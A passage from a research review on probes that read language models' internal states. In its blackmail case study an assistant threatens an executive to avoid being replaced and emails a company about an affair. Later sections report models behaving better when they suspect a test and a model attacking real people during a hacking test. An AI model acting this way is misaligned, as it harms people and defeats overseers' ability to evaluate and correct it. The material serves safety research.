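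The last probe in the table doesn't classify disobedience as lying, because of its questions that demand a wrong answer. But removing known shortcuts one at a time doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the brackets and two similar tests, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. It must have relied on something that none of these tests covered.

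### Trigger words in harmless requests

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem with vocabulary. A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program, but a probe that has learned to react to "kill" will flag the question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on harmless questions of this kind in *False Sense of Security*, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

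To train the same probes, Wang and colleagues fitted a support vector machine, another simple classifier, to the last token's vector for harmful and harmless prompts from public datasets. In the usual test, on held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. But a method that only counts words and short phrases, without using a language model, mostly scored above 95% too. High accuracy on this test therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects harm or vocabulary.

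The probes performed far worse on other datasets. One was trained on Llama 3.1 70B's vectors for harmful prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset and harmless prompts from Alpaca. It flagged only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 5.4% of the requests in a new harmless dataset, so lowering the cutoff would probably not have helped. The form of the prompts may have contributed, because the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while the harmless ones, like AdvBench's harmful requests, were mostly instructions.

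To test the role of sentence form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the structure. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts to remove their typical phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

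These figures may overstate the effect of sentence form. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that resembled the original words, and one of its examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model might well connect such an odd phrase with the original, and rewording would remove that clue along with the sentence form.

When asked directly, three smaller models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four of the datasets as harmful or harmless. This shows that the probes didn't fail because the models couldn't distinguish the two. Even a better probe might not be able to read the answer from the plain request, though, because asking the question changes the vectors.

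### From short prompts to very long ones

Google DeepMind had a different problem with probes it built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They trained most of the probes on prompts of ordinary length, then tested them on prompts with a harmful request placed before, after or within very large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

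The simplest probe scores every token and takes the mean. Suppose tokens in a harmful request score 4, all others score −1, and the cutoff is 0. A 300-token prompt with 200 harmful tokens averages

(200 × 4 − 100 × 1) / 300 ≈ 2.3

and the probe flags it. If the same 200 tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000, the mean is about −1.0, and the probe misses the request even though it scores every harmful token correctly.

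Taking the highest score instead prevents this dilution but causes false alarms. If a harmless token has a probability p of scoring above the cutoff by accident, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a prompt of n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, this is 0.03% for 300 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues found a good compromise in averaging over every window of ten neighboring tokens and taking the highest average. A single odd token then has less influence, and distant text can't dilute the signal. Their results show both problems:

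| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also fitted on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

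(An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The last two probes in the table are variants of it.)

Training the probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. The window method gets most of the benefit while training only on short prompts. This suggests that the direction learned from short prompts carried over reasonably well to long ones, and that the main problem was how the probe combined the scores.

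The long test prompts favored the window method because each contained a complete harmful request in one place. In conversations where the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, the same probe missed 26% of attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% when asked directly.

Google's training data also contained harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a past data breach, which is the obvious remedy for false alarms caused by trigger words. The window probe flagged 6.7% of new questions of this type, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Wang and colleagues found much higher rates, from 40% to 80%, but used different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same security questions as the window probe, so some of them are hard to classify by any method.

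Kramár and colleagues used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Google has used these findings for probes that now monitor Gemini.

### Which changes a probe survives

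A probe is most likely to transfer when the new texts change both classes in the same way and leave the difference between them intact, as translation can. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe fitted to separate lies from honest replies in English had a mean AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Because the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest replies, the paper also repeats the test with filler text that makes their lengths equal.

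Changing the topic does a probe little harm for the same reason. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, set of facts, layer and choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the set of facts explained only 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. The 70.6% depends on how varied the instructions were, but repeating the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B gave almost the same share. For a probe of this kind, choosing the right contrast between honesty and deception is therefore much more useful than collecting facts about more subjects.

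Deception probes can do worse when the deception takes a different form than in their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares two tests of probes fitted on honest and deceptive instructions. In the first, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same reply and differ only in the instructions before it. The best probe scored 0.992. In the second, a role-play test, the replies also differ, and no probe scored above 0.706. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.964 on role-play in a 70-billion-parameter model, so using a large model may partly compensate for the mismatch.

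Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found even larger differences between types of lie in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They fitted probes on a mixture of lies and tested them on Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. At the deeper of two layers, a logistic regression had these AUROCs:

| Type of lie | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Following an instruction to convince the user of something false about the model, such as that it is human | 0.84 |
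| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to avoid helping with something dangerous | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 |

More complex probes did not consistently perform better. Probes fitted on data from the same test averaged 0.93, but the comparison isn't exact because they read the vector after a follow-up question about deception.

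Faulty labels may explain part of the third result. When Cooney and colleagues checked a version of that dataset made with Llama 3.3 70B, an automated reviewer disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labeled as lies. But random labeling mistakes would only pull a score towards 0.5, so they can't explain the 0.13 in the last row, where the probe consistently rated false denials as more honest than true answers. One possible reason is that the probe had learned to associate honesty with sounding like a well-behaved assistant, as a model does when it refuses to help with something dangerous.

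## Goals and plans that appear only in context

Trigger words mislead probes because a text can contain "kill" or "deceive" when nobody intends to do either. The problem is more basic with isolated words, because when the whole input is "deceive", there is nobody to deceive and nothing to gain by it. The resulting vector may therefore lack whatever the model represents when it is deceiving someone.

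### The argument against isolated words

The argument rests on three premises:

1. A goal relates a system to a situation. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that, given a position, it tends to choose moves that lead to a win.
2. A lone word supplies no situation. "Checkmate" comes with no board, no opponent and no move to choose.
3. A model's vectors reflect its current input. Training can store a tendency in the weights, but the vectors show it only when the text calls for it.

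If all three hold, the vector for a lone "deceive" can represent the idea of deception while no deception is going on. The concept is then mentioned but not operative. A concept is mentioned when the text names or discusses it, and operative when it shapes what the model does next. Either can occur without the other:

| What the model is doing | Deception mentioned? | Deception operative? |
| --- | --- | --- |
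| Explaining how con artists deceive pensioners | yes | no |
| Telling a tenant that a broken elevator passed its inspection | no | yes |
| Writing "I will deceive the tenant" in its reasoning, then doing so | yes | yes |
| Giving a recipe for bread | no | no |

A researcher with isolated words can compare only the first kind of case with the last.

The sleeper agents from the previous section support the third premise, since the year in the prompt affected their vectors much more when the task was coding.

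The second premise is less certain. A chat model that receives "deceive" as a user's entire message has the small task of replying, perhaps by asking what the user means. But the task is much the same when the message is "bake", so the difference between the two vectors still reflects little of what deceiving involves.

Even if the premises are true, isolated words may be useful. A model might use the same direction to follow a story about a liar and to lie, which would save space in its vectors. In that case, lone words would help a researcher find the direction. They would not necessarily give a good detector, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the direction fitted on lone words makes an angle θ with the operative direction. Then, leaving everything else in the vector aside,

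score = (strength of the mention) + cos θ × (strength of the operative concept)

Suppose a lecture on fraud has a mention strength of 3 and an operative strength of 0, while a lie that never uses the word has a mention strength of 0 and an operative strength of 2. The probe scores the lecture 3 whatever the angle between the mention and operative directions. It scores the lie 2 if the directions are identical, 1 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are 90 degrees apart. The lecture ranks above the lie in every case, including when the directions are identical, which is the case most favorable to isolated words.

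### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the model has to end the second line with a suitable word. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Using a sparse dictionary of features similar to a sparse autoencoder's, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Neither word was in the prompt. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

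To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and strengthened a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They did this at one token at a time, and only the change at the line break affected the probability of the final word. They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and it often changed the whole line to lead up to that word. For example, a second line about a peaceful night became one about a green meadow.

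"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that in only about half of the poems examined were there features for words the model planned to write later. The feature dictionary may have missed the plans in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

The "green" feature is also active on the word "green" in many ordinary contexts, even when it is misspelled, so a researcher could probably have found the feature by giving the model the word alone. This supports the idea of a shared direction. But the researcher could not have learned from the isolated word that the model uses the feature to plan an ending, or that it does so at the line break.

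Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same mechanism in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of many sizes. They first fitted linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes were clearly more accurate than probes fitted at the next token, the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In ordinary text, however, probes trained to predict a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

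They then used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied vectors from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one case, the patched model wrote a line ending in "appear". These are the success rates when they copied the vectors from every layer at one position:

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
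| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break. The other models used the earlier rhyme word directly when the rhyme was due, although a probe could also read the rhyme at the line break in the largest of these.

Ma and Rui copied vectors one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B. Around layer 30, copying the rhyme word's vector stopped having much effect on the rhyme, and copying the line break's vector began to affect it. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, so the rates are imprecise, but copying vectors from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced the new rhyme.

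*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The evidence comes from steering the models with the difference between average vectors. According to Ma and Rui, most of the models kept the relevant information at the rhyme word. But a vector there could contain only the sound that the next line must match, and changing that sound would change the ending even if the model had not chosen a word in advance.

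There is better evidence of a plan when the planned word affects the words before it, which *What's the plan?* calls backward planning. For example, a model has to write "an" before it can answer "elephant". If changing the planned answer also changes "an" to "a", that is hard to explain unless the model was already preparing the later word.

### Named emotions and operative ones

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested the difference between mentioned and operative concepts more directly. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and built their vectors from stories instead of single words. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, and the researchers averaged its vectors over the text of each story, starting at the 50th token. Then

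vector for "afraid" = (average over stories about fear) − (average over all emotions)

They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varied most, since these could carry information unrelated to emotion.

Such a vector might still respond mainly to emotional vocabulary, so Sofroniew and colleagues tried inputs in which the words and the situation come apart:

- In one set of prompts, the user describes a situation but never names the emotion, as when someone who has been out of work for 18 months gets an eviction notice. The vector for the fitting emotion, here "desperate", responded strongly.
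- In another prompt, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol for pain and asks for more. Only the dose changes, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the higher dose, although the user expresses only pleasure.
- In a third, the user is either feeling or not feeling some emotion. At the word itself, early layers responded similarly to both. By the late layers, the response to the negated version had dropped almost to zero.

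The early layers thus tracked which words appeared, while the later layers tracked what those words meant for the reply. If this holds generally, a probe fitted on isolated words and read in an early layer would mostly detect mentions. Fitting it in a later layer might help, but an isolated word comes with no dose or negation for those layers to process.

Emotion scores at the last token before the reply correlate strongly with those in the reply itself. In this study, that token is the colon after "Assistant", which is the same in every conversation and has no emotional meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts where the user's feelings should differ from the assistant's, such as a message from someone cheerfully putting all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of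 the user's message. The scores at these two positions had a correlation of only 0.11 with each other.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a vector that would show a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the emotion had no bearing on the current sentence. They fitted a probe on dialogues in which speakers expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified the right one of 15 emotions 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But the natural documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and they suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that if the model does keep track of a lasting emotion, it may do so in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or it may leave the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed.

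Goals, too, could appear only in context. An assistant that intends to mislead a customer about a refund may represent that intention only at the few tokens where it decides what to say about refunds. A low probe score during earlier small talk would not show that the goal was absent.

The emotion vectors also depend on who has the emotion. In dialogues, the vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's. If deception works similarly, a probe fitted on conversations in which a user lies could miss lies by the assistant. The vectors from stories about fictional characters were closer to those for the current speaker, which may explain why they also worked on the assistant.

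### An agent looking for a square

Researchers can define a goal more clearly when they study agents, because they can compare each action with the best one available. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids with walls towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and chose one move at a time.

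The researchers fitted probes to the vectors at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any information about a particular grid had to reach them through attention. A small neural network took one of these vectors and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11-by-11 grids it was right for 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The network's top predictions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids.

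Reasoning changed what the probes could read. Accuracy for the map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. A separate decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once:

| Correct moves from the start | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

The model's vectors contained more information about the layout and later moves before it reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards. A researcher who sampled only one of these moments would have drawn a different conclusion about what the model represents.

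The prompt shows where the goal square is, so a probe that finds the square in the model's vectors may be detecting a fact about the grid rather than a goal. A useful control would be to show the model the same grid and ask it to count the walls. If the probe located the goal square equally well during that task, its success would not show that the model was using the square as a goal.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's actions fitted the decoded map by taking moves that were wrong on the real grid and checking them against the map. On average, 57.9% of these moves were optimal on the map. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal, but the figure needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid.

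Interventions gave less support. Changing the vectors at the formatting tokens in a single layer did not affect the moves. The researchers could change the moves only by replacing vectors in every layer at once, either where the prompt describes the grid or at the token just before the move. Much of what the probes found may therefore have been readable but unused at that position, like the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3.

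One experiment complicates the distinction between mentioned and operative concepts. Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid with no door, so it had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When there were two equally short routes and a key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. They suspect that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress. (The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have contributed.)

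An association of this kind might well show up in the isolated representation of "key". A researcher could not tell from the word alone that the association would make an agent leave its route, but seeing it could suggest testing for that effect.

### Looking for a goal in context

A good search for goals starts with transcripts that differ in the goal but share their vocabulary. For example, an assistant might recommend one of two insurance policies. In half of the transcripts, its instructions are to maximize the commission, not the customer's savings, and in the other half, to maximize the customer's savings, not the commission. Both instructions contain the same words, so a probe that only counts words can't distinguish them.

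The goals should also not determine the answer in the training data, or the probe may learn which policy the assistant is about to recommend. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the policies carefully:

| Case | Policy with the higher commission | Cheaper policy for the customer | Recommended for commission | Recommended for savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals agree | A | A | A | A |
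| Goals conflict | A | B | A | B |

If the researcher fits the probe only on cases where both goals lead to the same recommendation, the recommendation can't reveal the goal. The probe should read a position such as the last token before the reply, not the word "commission". It could still have learned the word order of the instructions, so the test transcripts need different wording. Some should only imply the goal, for example by mentioning that the assistant's operator earns money only from policy A.

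An intervention can then test whether the direction affects the model's recommendation. Adding the direction before the reply should switch the recommendation from B to A when the goals conflict and leave it unchanged when they agree. If the recommendation switches in both cases, the direction probably pushes the model towards a particular policy or damages its reasoning. Random directions of the same length provide a further check.

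This design only works for goals that the researcher can state in an instruction and then swap, which rules out goals hidden in the weights. For those, the researcher can instead vary whether the situation calls for the goal. For example, Cooney and colleagues trained one model that assumes the user is a woman but denies making this assumption. An auditor who suspected this could ask the model to translate "I am happy" and "I am sad" into French, where only the word for "happy" has different forms for men and women. With enough adjectives of both kinds, balanced for meaning, the average difference between the two groups would reflect whether the translation requires a gender.

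An ordinary model also has to choose a gender in such sentences, so the auditor should subtract the same difference in the model before the special training:

effect of training = (gendered − neutral, trained model) − (gendered − neutral, original model)

where each term is an average vector just before the translation. The subtraction assumes that both models use roughly the same directions, which the auditor can check by moving a probe for something unrelated from one to the other. It also assumes that the auditor already has a suspicion. Without one, a more practical start is to collect replies that look odd and ask what situations they have in common.

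### A worked case: blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues used a safety test that shows how several of these steps work on a long, realistic text. In the test, an assistant called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to restrict or replace Alex. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. In some runs, Alex threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle drops the plan.

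The researchers wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each 50 times. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active in versions that led to more blackmail, and the "calm" vector less active. This pattern was already present at the colon before Alex's reply, when the text is still identical in all 50 runs of a version and Alex has written nothing about threats. In one transcript, the "desperate" vector was also very active when the model read Kyle's plea to keep the affair secret. The desperation at that point was Kyle's, so a high score in the emails alone would have been weak evidence of what Alex would do.

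Six versions are too few to rule out other explanations, and they may have differed in many ways besides how desperate the situation was. Steering, which adds a vector to the model's own vectors or subtracts one from them, gives better evidence. In a version where the model used blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, adding the "desperate" vector or subtracting the "calm" vector increased blackmail, and the opposite changes reduced it. The vectors added or subtracted were at most a tenth as long as the model's own vectors usually are.

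The count of blackmail cases missed some effects. When the researchers subtracted "calm" most strongly, Alex often emailed the whole company about the affair. The graders did not count this as blackmail because Alex had made no threat, though it was arguably worse. Someone looking only at the blackmail rate could have concluded that strong steering made the model safer.

These results locate a representation of desperation, which influences the behavior, but they don't locate the goal. Desperation makes drastic action more likely whatever the goal is. To find a representation of the goal of avoiding replacement, the researchers would need matched scenarios in which Alex is equally desperate for another reason, such as a patient in danger.

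The case also limits the argument against stimuli from outside the situation. The vectors came from stories about other characters, yet they changed what an AI assistant did in an office, so a vector doesn't always have to come from the situation in which it affects behavior. Stories do differ from isolated words, however, because they contain people with something at stake.

### When the model suspects a test

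A scenario written for an experiment is also a context, and models increasingly recognize when they are in one. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail study, because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to ever blackmail in this scenario. The study needed runs with blackmail to compare with runs without it.

Newer models show more of this awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 could mean that the model represented the situation as a test, but with no connection to anything it did. A score of 6 or more required a link to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level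 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. However, cheema points out that the published results don't show how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

The trend extends beyond one company. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months. For instance, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

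*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test on their own than when the prompt announces one, as it did here.

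This can ruin a probe for harmful goals. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of the scenarios designed to tempt it and in 10% of ordinary conversations, and that a probe detects nothing except this suspicion. Its AUROC for telling tempting scenarios from ordinary conversations is

(1 + 0.80 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.85

If harmful transcripts look more artificial than harmless ones, a probe may learn to detect signs of a test, and a researcher might mistake it for a good detector of harmful goals. It would fail in the most dangerous case, where the model has a harmful goal and doesn't think anyone is testing it. To prevent this, the researcher can vary the goal and the signs of a test separately, so that harmful and harmless transcripts look equally artificial. The researcher can then check that the probe's score doesn't rise when only the signs of a test are added.

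Measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested is also difficult. According to *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the usual approach was to ask the model whether the situation looked like a test. But the question mentions testing, so it may create the representation that the researcher is looking for. Recording the vectors before asking is safer. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, because a model can recognize a test without writing this in its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

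A model's written suspicion that it is in a simulation may not explain its behavior either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The belief that nobody was real may have influenced the attacks, or the model may only have written it as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.
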